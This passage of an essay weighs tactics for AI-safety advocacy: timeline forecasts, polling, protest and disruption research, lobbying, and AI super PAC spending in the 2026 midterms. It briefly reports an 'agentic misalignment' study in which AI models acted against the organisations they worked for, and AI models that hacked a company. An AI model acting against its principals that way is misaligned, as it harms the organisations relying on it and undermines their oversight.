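Even so, some of these numbers can be put into the worked example if each milestone is treated as T. Ord gives only a 10% chance that his milestone will arrive in the next three years, so the slow tactic scores 22.5% and the fast one at most 10%. In March, Kokotajlo, probably the best-known forecaster of short timelines, gave about a 28% chance that transformative AI would arrive before the current presidential term ends in January 2029. That gives the slow tactic about 18%, still well above the fast one's maximum of 10%.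 The November forecast is much closer to the example's shorter outlook. If there is a 35–65% chance that T ends before 2028, the fast tactic scores only about 4% to 7%, and the slow tactic beats it only if a world that reaches 2028 safely has more than a 40% chance of lasting until late 2029.

### The case for urgency

In early 2025, some people working on AI governance concluded that recent events had made many of their plans outdated. The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic had said they expected AGI within about three years. OpenAI had found that models gave better answers if they spent longer reasoning, and DeepSeek, a Chinese company, had reproduced the method much more cheaply, which suggested that the American lead was small. Donald Trump had returned to the White House, and his administration was much less likely than a Democratic one to copy European rules. These advocates wanted to discount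 heavily any plan that needed several years, and to ask how all current work could make a difference within a few.

Some people accept both premises of the argument that advocacy is too slow, and conclude that the tactics must change. Their position doesn't require short timelines to be more likely than not. Even a 30% chance of AGI within four years might be enough to make that scenario the priority, because it would come first and because much of the work would still be useful if AGI took longer. Their choice of tactics is the weak point, because some of them recommended not only media work and jobs at leading AI companies but also building a mass movement, which is hard to do quickly.

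The formula counts a success the same whenever T falls, but one reader of *Broad Timelines* argues in a comment that success is worth more and effort achieves more if T is short. Fewer people are working on that case, the situation will have changed less from the one they know today, and there is more danger to remove. This reader puts the chance that AI will fully automate AI research at about 25% within two and a half years and 50% within five. These probabilities are lower than the November forecast's, but the reader still thinks most people should concentrate on short timelines.

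*Are short AI timelines really higher leverage*, a research note, tries to quantify this by comparing worlds in which AI fully automates AI research in 2027, 2035 or 2045, leaving aside how likely each one is. The note estimates that if humanity avoids an AI takeover, the future is worth 30–50% more in the 2035 case than in the 2027 case, mainly because a small group is more likely to seize extreme power if automation comes early. Working on the 2027 case therefore makes sense only if it reduces the risk of takeover by at least 30–50% more than working on the 2035 case would, say by 1.5 percentage points instead of 1.

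According to the note, experienced researchers and policymakers who can start at once plausibly meet that test. Funders probably don't, since it is hard to spend billions of dollars well in a year, and they should plan for something closer to 2035. The underlying estimates are rough, and the note calls some of them "illegible guesses". But the distinction between funders and the other two groups seems more reliable than the percentages, because it depends mostly on how long it takes to hire people and set up projects.

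### The case for patience

*To Address AI Risks, Draw Lessons From Climate Change*, an essay published on the blog Second Thoughts in 2023, recommends the opposite: "play the long game". In 1975 solar panels cost about 400 times what they do now, and nobody could have passed a law requiring a switch to clean energy. The first World Climate Conference met in 1979, and governments reached the Paris Agreement in 2015. The essay's best example is the Inflation Reduction Act, the US law that committed hundreds of billions of dollars to clean energy. Many of its details were fairly new, but they came from organisations that had spent years working out policies and earning the trust of politicians and their staff. The essay concludes that AI safety advocates should build such organisations before they know exactly what to ask for.

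The essay disputes the first premise. It holds that "we still have time to prepare", because the disruption of the next few years will resemble problems that society already knows how to handle, while the really serious risks come later. That was easier to believe in 2023. Thirty-six years passed between the first climate conference and Paris, and even the Institute's experts think AGI will probably come sooner than that if it comes this century. The essay itself concedes that AI will probably move faster than climate change, perhaps much faster, so that safety work must speed up or regulation must slow AI down. (Whether governments should slow AI is a separate question.)

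Another part of the essay's argument holds even if the first premise is true. An organisation that already has trained staff, draft laws and friends in government can act much faster when an opportunity comes. In the model, the years spent building the organisation shorten the lead time of everything it does afterwards. This is a reason to doubt the second premise, that the usual tactics must take longer than the time available. But such slow preparation helps little if the critical moment comes before the organisation is ready.

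Ord's 2014 paper *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* gives one reason to wait and four to start early. The reason to wait is "nearsightedness". People see distant threats less clearly, so someone who spends a decade on a specific danger may find that it was the wrong one, or that others would have dealt with it anyway. But it pays to correct a wrong course early, to improve skills and organisations while there is more time to use them, and to recruit early, since recruits bring in more recruits. The fourth reason to start early is that some work has "serial depth", meaning that each stage must be complete before the next begins. Ord was least sure of this effect, but it seems to fit legislation well, since a standards committee can't finish before parliament has voted, however many lobbyists advocates hire.

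In 2014, Ord concluded that specific research done then could easily be worth less than a tenth as much as the same research done later, while work on growth or direction could be worth ten times as much. He assumed that most of the risk from AI was 25 to 35 years away. The research note on leverage reports that effective altruism, the movement from which much AI safety work grew, has historically grown by 10–25% a year. Even the lower rate would multiply a movement almost elevenfold over 25 years, but the higher rate would not quite double it over three. A danger three years away is also easier to see than one 30 years away, so nearsightedness matters less. Anyone who accepts Ord's reasoning but now expects the danger much sooner should therefore do more direct work and less movement building than he advised.

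Ord thinks forecasts should cover a wide range of dates, and he applies a close variant of the formula to his own work. A book takes about five years to have a real effect. He puts the chance of transformative AI arriving by then at about one in five, so the book keeps 80% of its value. He guesses that when someone's best option takes five to ten years to produce results, it remains the best about half the time even after allowing for the chance that AI arrives first. Ord can accept that dangerous AI may come within a few years and that many tactics take longer, but he rejects the conclusion that those tactics will therefore fail. A reader who gives transformative AI an 80% chance of arriving within five years would calculate that the book keeps only 20% of its value.

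A wide spread does not favour every slow project equally. Ord notes that by 2035 different people will be in power, the leading AI companies may have changed, and high unemployment could have transformed public opinion. A slow campaign built around today's Congress may be useless by then, while a trained and trusted organisation could adapt.

Ord recommends that governments and civil society do more to prepare for an early arrival, but suspects that AI safety specialists may already focus too heavily on that case. Another reader disagrees, having seen almost no research on how to solve problems other than alignment if time were short. In an August 2026 interview with Robert Wiblin, Ord argued for a balanced portfolio but agreed that work aimed at short timelines has special advantages. Mowshowitz, whose timelines are much shorter, also wants plans that cover both cases. He calls a plan bad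 if it needs more time than a 2027 arrival would allow, and equally bad if it has no fallback should AI take longer. By that standard, a movement has a bad plan if it puts all its effort into either a three-year campaign for a statute or stopping AI in 2027.

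## Do public campaigns and protests work?

A public campaign can change what people think, how willing they are to act, and what governments or companies do. Polls measure opinion fairly well, and a few experiments have tested what makes people willing to act on AI. The best evidence of effects on policy comes from older movements.

### What people think, and how much they care

Most Americans already agree with advocates about the pace of AI. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a late-September poll of 2,140 adults by the AP-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research, in which 64% said AI was developing too quickly and 8% too slowly. Majorities in both parties said too quickly (76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans). *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026), released two days after that poll closed, found that 73% were very or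 somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. Given four options on pace, 47% of respondents chose slowing down and 30% chose stopping work on powerful systems until someone can evaluate their safety.

When Quinnipiac also asked which worried people more, 52% chose humans using AI to do harm and 33% chose autonomous AI agents doing it, so many of the 73% may be thinking of misuse rather than loss of control. Both polls came just after a month of alarming news, including Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic. But the share expecting AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, 53%, had hardly changed since March, which suggests the news did not create the pessimism.

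A bigger problem is that asking people whether AI threatens human survival raises the subject for them, and agreeing is easy. To learn whether an issue might decide votes, pollsters ask people to name the most important problem themselves, or to say how much each of many issues matters to them. Saad (2026), in the Gallup report *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm*, reports that the leading priorities before the November midterm elections were the economy, healthcare and the Iran war. Wiblin (2026), in *Feel powerless about AI risk?*, thinks public opinion could matter more than the AI companies do, but accepts that the people who worry about AI do not yet consider it extremely important.

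Climate campaigners have had the same trouble for years. Deiseroth (2026), in *I know a misleading climate poll when I see one*, writes that generic climate messages "always test well" but that this seldom brings politicians any real benefit. She is not neutral, since her essay appeared on the site of the Searchlight Institute, a think tank that has urged Democrats to stop mentioning climate change, as Fortune's *The Earth is sizzling, but 'climate hushing' is hot right now* (2026) reports. But she used to run the polling firm Data for Progress, and AI campaigners now cite that firm's finding that 68% of voters back a pause on advanced AI.

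However, voters can punish a politician over an issue they would not think to name as their top concern. In 2023 fewer than 0.5% of Americans named AI as their top political issue, but the same was true of Medicare and Social Security, which politicians are very wary of cutting. In Britain, *UK Compass*, which combines focus groups with a survey of 2,774 adults, concludes that views on AI increasingly affect how people vote.

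Concern is also becoming more partisan. In 2023, 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives worried that AI might end humanity. By September 2026 the figures were 61% and 44%, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. The public doesn't yet see either party as the one to trust on AI, since 39% of the AP-NORC sample trusted neither to handle it well. If the issue becomes tied to one party, a campaign could gain supporters and still lose the votes it needs from the other party to pass a law.

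### Which messages lead people to act

In March 2026, Social Change Lab published a randomised trial of which AI harms make people willing to act. In the trial, 3,467 British adults read about AI harms. Social Change Lab had registered its plans beforehand, which makes it harder to cherry-pick results. On the trial's index of willingness to act, environmental harms scored 100, job losses 58, harms to relationships 38 and human extinction 14, the lowest score. More than a quarter of participants signed a real petition for AI regulation by the end. Anger was the only emotion that predicted action, and people responded more to harms that are happening now and to harms that fall on others, especially people they feel responsible for.

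A top score of exactly 100 suggests that the index is relative. If so, it ranks the harms but does not measure how many more people would attend a meeting about water use than one about extinction. The finding on anger is a correlation, and people who anger easily may be more willing to act anyway. News coverage probably affected the results too. Anger about child safety rose in the participants' written answers during the week when a scandal over fake nude images made with the chatbot Grok was getting the most attention.

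*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and also found existential risk the weakest theme, in every demographic group. Jobs and children ranked highest, whereas in the British trial jobs ranked well behind the environment. Because the two studies agree on the weakest theme but not the strongest, the result for existential risk looks more reliable. The paper suggests that this theme does poorly because people push away thoughts of their own death, find exponential change hard to imagine, and see no part for themselves in a story where everybody dies.

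Warnings of extinction can still change beliefs. In experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi found that such warnings raised concern about catastrophe without lowering concern about more immediate harms. A message can evidently change people's opinions while doing little to make them act. The averages may also hide a few people who are strongly moved by the fear of extinction, which matters because a new movement depends heavily on its most committed members.

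Some advocates conclude that campaigns should start with near-term harms and raise larger ones later. Britain's Online Safety Act is a precedent. After 14-year-old Molly Russell died in 2017, her father campaigned against the harmful material Instagram had shown her. The campaign helped produce the Act, which covers far more than that kind of material. But the Act did not become law until 2023, almost six years after her death, and it regulates products already on the market.

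Opposition to data centres shows that local grievances can mobilise people, but addressing them may not make AI safer. More than 800 community groups in 49 US states are fighting data centre projects, mostly over water, electricity bills and noise. Early in 2026, a petition in one small Pennsylvania town gathered over 1,800 signatures and stopped a data centre. By comparison, PauseAI's largest protest up to then, held in London in February, drew about 300 people. But a company could satisfy many of these local groups by paying for its own power and building somewhere else, without making any AI model safer.

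Minh Nguyen, a former climate activist who now works in AI, told Transformer he fears that an alliance with broader anti-AI groups would bring in many passionate people who misunderstand the problem, and gave data centre water use as an example. Cathy Rogers of Social Change Lab replies that specialists underestimate how well the public can follow complicated subjects. Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, goes further, arguing that involving the public is not very dangerous and that the harm from too much regulation is tiny compared with the harm from too little. People who think catastrophe is likely have good reason to agree with her, but a badly drafted law can also use up the political support for a better one.

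### What the campaigns are doing now

The campaign with the largest potential audience is Team Human, which recruits YouTube creators. According to Team Human's *#TeamHuman*, the creators who have signed its statement have more than 300 million subscribers between them. That total counts some people more than once, and subscribers to a channel such as Mark Rober's, which makes science videos, do not necessarily support a treaty. The statement calls for "a global slowdown through international agreements", and for governments to track AI chips and set up a watchdog modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. The Center for AI Safety, a US nonprofit, has promised to deliver the signatures to lawmakers in Washington and Brussels. The creators' reasons for signing include AI models that hacked a real company, misinformation and the environment.

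Other campaigners are building coalitions of organisations. The signatories of *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) include the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the Congress of Christian Leaders, the Institute for Family Studies and PauseAI. Few other causes would unite these groups. Social Change Lab had complained in Waging Nonviolence (2025) that protests about AI were scattered and local, each aimed at one harm, and had never joined up as the climate movement did. The declaration partly addresses this, though an organisation can sign a statement without asking its members to do anything.

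Smaller efforts ask more of each person. Michael Trazzi, one of the 2025 hunger strikers, spent a week outside Google DeepMind's London offices because he thought a one-day protest was too easy to ignore. In November, Grace (2026) proposed Firebell in *Memo*. Its members would endorse a statement that AI is an emergency and then "make noise" about it. Her suggestions include literal noise, such as ringing bells across a city at eight every evening, and outside AI companies when they take a more dangerous step.

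In *AI safety grassroots work needs funding and volunteers*, Gates (2026) argues that grassroots work may be the most underfunded part of AI safety, given its urgency and potential. Gates, who founded the grassroots group Humans in Control, thinks there is probably little time left to slow AI down. Groups that are always short of money become cautious and miss chances to act, and Gates wants donors to move within weeks, not months. The post also collects descriptions of grassroots groups, but most were written by the groups themselves and none have been independently verified, so donors can't yet tell which groups get results.

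Gates concedes that it takes time to move money and more time to turn it into results. That delay could be a reason to hurry or to spend the money elsewhere. Under the lead-time model, it favours groups that already have organisers and members, since a new group would spend much of the available time recruiting. Grassroots groups may also be cheap enough that a small chance of success justifies the cost, but without independent figures that is largely a guess.

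### The campaign against genetically modified crops

The European campaign against genetically modified (GM) crops is probably the most encouraging precedent, because it won before any disaster had shown the technology to be dangerous. Environmental groups and Green politicians had questioned the safety of these crops since the 1980s, when most of the public had never heard of them. The first GM crops reached Europe in 1996, in the same month that the mad cow disease crisis destroyed much of people's trust in food regulators. The disease had nothing to do with genetic modification, but the crisis acted as a focusing event, a sudden, visible event that temporarily moves an issue up the political agenda.

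The protests against GM food were often small and staged for the cameras. Activists dressed as superheroes occupied the headquarters of Monsanto, the leading GM seed company, and others protested naked at the World Food Summit. Consumer groups, religious groups and farmers joined in. Between 1996 and 1999, opposition to GM food rose from 46% to 65% in France, from 33% to 51% in Britain and from 51% to 81% in Greece. Hostile press coverage probably caused much of this increase.

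Policy followed quickly, and in 1997 several countries banned GM crops that the European Union had approved. From March 1998 to the spring of 1999, campaigners got the major supermarkets to remove GM ingredients from their products. In June 1999 five governments refused to approve any new GM crops, which was enough to block approvals across the EU for several years. In 2018 European farmers grew about 0.1 million hectares of GM crops, compared with more than 70 million in the United States.

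The campaign took a little over three years counting from the arrival of the crops, and more than a decade counting from the first activists. The shorter figure shows that opinion and policy can shift within the time that many AI advocates expect to have. But the organisations and their allies in government were already in place when mad cow disease made the public more willing to listen to them.

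Campaigners against GM food had an easier task than AI safety advocates in several ways. Shoppers gained little from GM food, while hundreds of millions of people use AI every week. Supermarkets could switch ingredients at modest cost, but frontier AI companies are pursuing much more distant profits and are less exposed to a boycott. GM crops also needed official approval, so a few reluctant governments could stop them by doing nothing. Companies generally don't need permission to train a new AI model, so advocates first have to get governments to create the power to stop them.

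Geography is the most serious difference. Europe's moratorium kept GM crops out of European fields even as American farmers went on planting them, and campaigners could fairly call that a victory. A European halt to frontier AI would not protect Europeans from a system built in California or China. Only the United States could come close to stopping frontier development on its own, because it has the leading companies and considerable control over the chip supply. But American politicians see AI as a race with China, and nobody saw GM maize that way.

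### When protest fails

Stop Huntingdon Animal Cruelty, a British campaign that began in the late 1990s, set out to close Huntingdon Life Sciences, a company that tested products on animals. Animal Charity Evaluators' *Better for Animals*, a review of research on protest, describes how the campaign pressured firms that did business with the laboratory, several of which stopped. The campaign's tactics included firebombing employees' cars. The company moved its financial centre to the United States and survived. Prosecutors charged many activists, and the government passed new laws against such campaigns.

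The firebombing seems to have frightened companies away, but it also gave the state a reason to crush the campaign before it reached its goal. The parallel with AI is fairly close, since AI protesters also target a few named companies. Those companies have far more money and political support than an animal-testing laboratory had.

Most protests have much smaller effects, in either direction. A Social Change Lab review, as summarised by Animal Charity Evaluators, estimated that protests shift public opinion by 2–5% and concluded, with only 40–60% confidence, that they have a small positive effect on policy. A two-year study in Britain, Sweden and Germany linked climate protests to a rise of 0.19 to 0.79 percentage points in the share of people intending to vote for green or pro-climate parties. The figures come mainly from rich democracies, and researchers tend to study famous protests, which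 probably did better than average.

### Does disruption help or hurt?

Protests that block roads or damage property draw attention to a cause but reduce support for it. Three US experiments, on protests about animal rights, police violence and Donald Trump, found that extreme tactics raised awareness but reduced support, though activists believed such tactics would win people over. Anthropocene Magazine's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025) reports two later experiments in which participants judged disruptive climate protesters more immoral than moderate ones and supported their group less.

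Disruptive protests seem to do less damage outside the laboratory. Social Change Lab's *Disruptive climate protests in the UK didn't lead to a loss* used three surveys of about 2,000 people each, the first taken before Just Stop Oil began a wave of protests, and found no fall in support for climate policies. *Disruptive environmental activism (2023–2025) had mixed but mainly positive effects* studied responses to news articles about such protests. The effect of one article was weak, and nobody knows whether many small effects add up or fade. After the group Animal Rising disrupted the Grand National horse race in 2023, people who had heard about the protest initially had worse attitudes towards animals. That link had gone after six months, and within about a year the race's organisers had changed their rules to protect the horses better.

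Disruptive tactics may suit AI better than most issues, because campaigners already have majority agreement and mainly lack attention. A tactic that loses some popularity could still be worthwhile if it moves the issue up people's list of priorities. In a survey of 120 experts on social change, 69% thought disruptive tactics were effective for issues with high public support, but only 30% thought so for issues with low support. The survey measured expert opinion rather than the effects of protests, and the agreement people express when polled about AI may be weaker than it looks.

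Disruption can also affect groups that had no part in it. A movement's radical wing can raise or lower support for its moderate wing, which is called the radical flank effect. The best experimental evidence that radicals help moderates comes from two online experiments about the animal rights and climate movements, which Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg ran with 2,772 people and published in 2022. Participants supported a moderate group more when they also read about a group with radical tactics, because the moderates seemed more reasonable by comparison. Radical demands alone did not have this effect.

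In British polling, Just Stop Oil's protests were likewise associated with higher support for Friends of the Earth, a moderate environmental group. Insulate Britain blocked major roads and was very unpopular, but people already working on home insulation told researchers that the attention had helped them. A radical group can make itself disliked while making moderate groups more acceptable, so these results are consistent with the experiments in which disruption backfired.

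The comparison holds only if people can tell the groups apart. Friends of the Earth had been well known for decades, but few people could say how PauseAI differs from Stop AI, and a legislator's aide may think of both as "the AI protesters". This makes Anton Leicht's fear for the moderates more plausible. The moderate AI groups will probably benefit less than Friends of the Earth did, at least until they are better known.

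### Violence

In November 2025, OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices after an alleged threat from an activist whom reports described as a senior member of Stop AI. Transformer reported that Stop AI and PauseAI both issued statements condemning any form of violence, which PauseAI's ban on lawbreaking already covered.

In experiments by Simpson and colleagues, radical tactics, including violence, made moderates look better. But participants only read descriptions of protest groups and answered questions, so the results don't show that violence would help a real movement, where it can injure people and lead to police investigations and new laws against protest. Animal Charity Evaluators find consistent evidence across movements that nonviolent campaigns do better than violent ones, and weaker evidence that a nonviolent radical wing helps a movement more than a violent one. Rogers thinks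 violence can "bring the whole movement down" by tarnishing people who had nothing to do with it.

AI safety advocates would have more to lose from violence than most movements, because many of their most useful allies work at the companies a violent person would attack. These allies include the staff who asked the US government in July 2026 for ways to slow AI. An attack would endanger them and make it harder for them to side publicly with the protesters. It would also give officials an easy reason to refuse meetings, and companies a reason to treat peaceful critics as a security problem.

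Condemning violence helps, but groups have little control over someone who has never joined them. The risk of violence also grows with the audience. A campaign that tells millions of people that AI could kill everyone will reach a few who conclude that ordinary politics is too slow and that anything is justified. Campaigners can't remove that risk without giving up the warning, but they can state their rules against violence each time they give it, offer frightened people something lawful to do, and report threats to the police.

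## Do lobbying and election spending work?

Public campaigns reach governments through voters. Lobbyists talk to officials directly, and election spenders try to change who holds office. Lobbying and election spending might seem to suit advocates who have little time, since a few hundred officials are a much smaller audience than a nation.

### The argument about political will

Charbel-Raphaël Segerie makes the fullest recent case for more lobbying in *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* (2026). He argues that people already know of many cheap measures for making AI safer, but companies and governments neglect them because their leaders do not believe the problem is real. He wants advocates to concentrate on the 100 to 1,000 most influential policymakers and the aides, advisers and journalists around them. He thinks most of these people have never had a serious conversation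 about catastrophic risk.

Segerie sorts policymakers into four levels. Those at level 0 know that serious people think there is a big problem. At level 1 they believe it themselves, and at level 2 they actively push for action. Those at level 3 are champions, who keep pushing even when they lose something by it or end up isolated. In his experience, senior policymakers typically start a meeting below level 0.

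He blames this partly on how the field uses its people. US AI governance has about 3.6 researchers for every advocate (202.5 full-time posts against 55.75). Industry, meanwhile, had 84 of the 97 meetings that senior European Commission officials held on AI in 2023, including ten with Google. Civil society had 12 and academics had one.

Segerie runs CeSIA, a French think tank that does this kind of advocacy, and he tells readers to discount his view accordingly. Both figures also come from interested parties. The director of an advocacy group estimated the staffing ratio, and Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, counted the meetings. In 2023 the EU was finishing the AI Act, so the companies it would regulate had an obvious reason to ask for meetings. Neither figure shows what the right ratio would be, and Segerie's suggestion of at least one advocate per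 researcher, perhaps three, is a guess.

There is also a good case for research, because lobbyists need to ask for something that works. When the nonprofit SaferAI rated companies' risk management, Anthropic scored highest at 35%, and a company that adopted every good practice found anywhere in the industry would have scored 59%. Political will could close that gap, but it is less clear that it could raise scores from 59% to 100%, because no company does those things yet and in some cases nobody may know how. One reader of Segerie's essay adds that AI systems that keep learning after release would invalidate many current safety tests, so a law built on those tests could go out of date quickly. Segerie replies that incident reports and outside testing would reveal when methods stop working, and that companies won't supply that evidence unless someone makes them.

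Other critics think advocacy can do harm. Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy, takes superintelligence fairly seriously but fears that early laws will lock in the wrong approach. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, warns that raising the alarm without concrete proposals can backfire, because some people who realize how powerful AI could be will rush to build it first. Segerie replies to Ngo that advocates now have plenty of concrete proposals. He thinks his real disagreement with Ball is about how likely catastrophe is.

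Much of lobbyists' best material also comes from research. Segerie himself uses an experimental study of "agentic misalignment" in all his presentations to policymakers. In the study, AI models acted against the organisations they were working for. He seems right about measures such as screening DNA orders, which biosecurity experts understood long before governments acted. His argument is weaker for superintelligence, because nobody can yet specify what a law should require a company to do to make such a system safe.

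### How far has Congress moved?

According to Segerie, about 40 members of the US Congress had publicly discussed AGI or loss of control by mid-2026, and the number was doubling roughly every 5.5 months. At that rate, the number would reach 268, a majority of the 535 voting members, after about 2.7 doublings, or 15 months.

That would be very fast, but the figures aren't quite consistent. Segerie also writes that the count was "a handful" in early 2023. If a handful means five, the number doubled three times in about 40 months, or once every 13 months. The 5.5-month doubling time can then apply to only part of that period, perhaps a recent burst. At one doubling every 13 months, reaching a majority would take about three years.

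The curve would also flatten, because the first members to speak were probably those who already cared about technology or had a keen aide. The rest have other priorities, and some trust the industry. In the standard model of this kind of growth, the logistic curve, growth slows as fewer reachable people remain. Starting from Segerie's faster rate, reaching a majority would then take about 20 months if every member is reachable and about 32 months if only 300 are. If fewer than 268 are reachable, there would never be a majority. Elections also remove members who have spoken, and advocates have to start again with their successors.

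A senator who talks about AGI may not support action on its risks, and may instead be arguing that America must build it first. Segerie places the 40 members at level 0 or 1 and counts only about three champions. They include Bernie Sanders, as well as Republican Josh Hawley and Democrat Richard Blumenthal, who introduced a bill to make developers test frontier systems for loss of control before release. Even if the number of champions grew as fast as Segerie's count of speakers, there would be only about 20 after 15 months.

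But a bill does not need 268 champions, because most members take their lead from party leaders, committee chairs or colleagues they trust. Winning over one committee chair could be worth more than dozens of speeches. The count of 40 is therefore a poor measure of progress, and could either overstate or understate it.

### What political science finds

The best-known study of American lobbying is *Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009), by Frank Baumgartner and four other political scientists. They followed 98 issues that people were lobbying the federal government about. About 60% of the campaigns to change policy failed. The two sides' resources explained less than 5% of the difference between success and failure, partly because rich and poor groups often end up on the same side. Defenders of existing policy had a great advantage because they need to stop a proposal only once. When policy did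 change, it usually changed a lot.

This means being outspent matters less than AI safety advocates tend to fear. But most of what they want is new law, so they usually have to overcome the status quo, which takes time. They have the advantage when the industry wants change, such as when it asks Congress to override state AI laws. However, the study covers only issues that lobbyists were already contesting, and money may matter more in keeping an issue off the agenda.

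David Broockman and Joshua Kalla have tested persuasion more directly. In deep canvassing, a canvasser talks with a voter for about ten minutes, listening without judgement and swapping personal stories. Segerie cites an effect of about 0.08 standard deviations. If opinion follows a bell curve with half of people on each side, that moves about three people in 100 across the middle. This is one of the best results anyone has found, since the two researchers estimate that ordinary campaign contact has an average effect close to zero on how people vote in general elections.

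Segerie concludes that one half-hour meeting with a minister's chief of staff will achieve "almost nothing", and that policymakers need to hear the same message repeatedly from independent people. He complains that funders treat the repetition as waste. His conclusion is plausible, but the canvassing studies only partly support it. They covered subjects such as immigration and transgender rights, on which many voters had firm views, whereas an official who has never heard of loss of control has no view to defend. A small effect from one conversation also doesn't prove that five conversations would have five times the effect.

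### Two attempts to brief lawmakers

ControlAI, a campaign group that began in Britain, keeps its method simple. Its staff ask to meet a legislator, explain the risk of extinction plainly, and ask the legislator to sign a public statement. They briefed more than 70 British parliamentarians in the first few months, and by December 2025 more than 100 had backed the group's call for binding rules on the most powerful AI systems. In Canada, one staff member, Samuel Buteau, assembled a cross-party group of MPs who signed a similar statement, and parliamentary hearings on superintelligence followed.

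One person got a national parliament to hold hearings, which is an impressive result for so few staff. It also shows that advocates can win public commitments quickly. The signatures are harder to value, because legislators who accept such a meeting may already be sympathetic, and a backbencher in Britain or Canada can sign a statement without being able to get a law passed. ControlAI's plan depends on signatures eventually putting pressure on ministers, which it has yet to demonstrate.

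The Center for AI Policy tried similar frankness in Washington. It wanted a licensing system for the most capable AI. In two years, it held more than 400 meetings with congressional staff, and in three cases offices accepted its edits to draft bills, for example to widen the powers of a safety office. It also endorsed about a dozen bills and helped some staff think about catastrophic risk for the first time. Its director estimated that an average congressional aide has 20 or 30 minutes a year to think about AI.

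The Center ran out of money and closed in 2025. Its former staff blame funders for preferring research and setting a very high bar for advocacy, but they also admit that the group made serious mistakes. It hired too quickly, put people in the wrong roles and could not agree on a direction, and two founding members left early. When asked what the Center had achieved, one of its own people said they didn't really know. This uncertainty makes it hard to call the closure either a scandal or a sensible decision. But the value of such a group lies mostly in relationships that become useful later, and closing it after two years wasted many of them.

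### Who spent what in the midterms

The most often quoted figure for spending on the 2026 midterm elections, $250 million, combines cryptocurrency and AI groups. In *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (2026), Molly White, a researcher who tracks technology companies' political spending, attributes $170 million of it to cryptocurrency groups. That leaves about $80 million for AI groups, close to the $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats reported in *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026).

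Leading the Future, a network on the industry's side, wants a single set of national rules that would override state laws. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and Greg Brockman and his wife Anna gave another $25 million. Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026) reported that by April the network said it had raised more than $140 million.

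Public First, its main rival, wants stronger safeguards. Sledge (2026) reports in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that Dario Amodei gave it $1 million. His company, Anthropic, gave millions to an associated nonprofit on the condition that none of the money be spent on elections. Each network has one arm for Democrats and another for Republicans.

The side favouring regulation spent more on candidates than the industry side did, although the industry had more money available. Gage (2026), in *The AI factions*, counts spending for or against federal candidates up to 6 November: $27.9 million from industry-aligned groups and $44.4 million from groups that want more safety or oppose the industry on populist grounds. In June, Fortune had put the totals at $22 million and nearly $28 million, so the industry side added about $6 million after the early primaries and its opponents added about $16 million.

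The most expensive fight was over Alex Bores, a New York state legislator and co-author of the RAISE Act, who ran in a Democratic primary for the House in June. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him, and Public First spent almost twice as much, about $15 million, supporting him. Bores lost despite this advantage, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). Leading the Future therefore kept one critic out of Congress without gaining an ally in his place. Bores's supporters take some comfort that he lost by only about four points, when they had expected ten or more.

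### How the close races went

After New York, AI groups mostly avoided spending on close contests. Sledge found in late October that only 5% of the two networks' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Leading the Future eventually spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats. White calls the crypto version of this strategy "back the winners". A group gives modest sums to candidates who are almost certain to win, which earns it goodwill and a high win rate. Crypto's largest network claimed success in about 92% of its races, but it won just 10 of the 18 competitive ones.

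The table shows AI money in eleven of the more closely fought races. It excludes crypto money and includes some spending from the primaries.

| Race | AI spending | Result |
|---|---|---|
| South Carolina, Senate | Industry side: $4.8 million for Darline Graham (R) | Graham lost |
| Michigan, Senate | Industry side: just over $1 million for Mike Rogers (R) | Rogers lost |
| Maine, Senate | Industry side: $810,000 for Susan Collins (R) | Collins lost |
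| Iowa, Senate | Industry side: $171,000 for Ashley Hinson (R) | Hinson lost |
| Kansas, Senate | Industry side: $81,000 for Roger Marshall (R) | Marshall lost |
| Nebraska, Senate | Public First: $274,000 for Pete Ricketts (R) | Ricketts won |
| Montana, 1st District | Leading the Future: $590,000 for Aaron Flint (R) | Flint conceded |
| North Carolina, 1st District | Leading the Future: $509,000 for Laurie Buckhout (R); Guardrails Alliance, which wants stronger rules: $612,000 against her | Buckhout lost |
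| Florida, 25th District | Leading the Future: $260,000 for Jared Moskowitz (D); Public First: $857,000 for Scott Singer (R) | Moskowitz won |
| Alabama, 2nd District | Public First: $960,000 for Rhett Marques (R) | Marques lost |
| Colorado, 8th District | Public First: $600,000 against Gabe Evans (R) | Evans lost |

The industry side won one of its eight races in the table, and Public First won two of its four. Party explains these results better than AI money does, although Michael Kleinman of the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, said in a statement two days after the vote that "the pro-human movement is winning." Democrats won ten of the eleven races. AI groups backed the Republican in ten, and nine of those Republicans lost. In the three races where AI money helped the Democrat, the Democrat won, whichever side the money came from. In Florida, the only race in the table where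 the two main networks backed opposing candidates, the industry's Democrat beat Public First's Republican.

Combining AI and crypto spending makes the industry's defeat look even worse. White (2026), in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*, reports that of twelve competitive races called by the next morning, the side backed by crypto and AI groups lost nine, on which those groups had spent $74.7 million. Crypto groups spent more than $64 million on one race, the Ohio Senate election, where AI groups spent nothing comparable. AI groups spent about $7 million on the losing side in six of the nine races.

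### Did voters punish the AI industry?

*How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) attributes the Democrats' winning control of Congress partly to anger over data centres. The clearest evidence comes from local ballot measures, where voters decided on data centres rather than candidates, and the industry lost 40 of 41. In South Carolina, the Democrat Annie Andrews attacked her opponent over the industry's money, using the nickname "Data Center Darline". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had already said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

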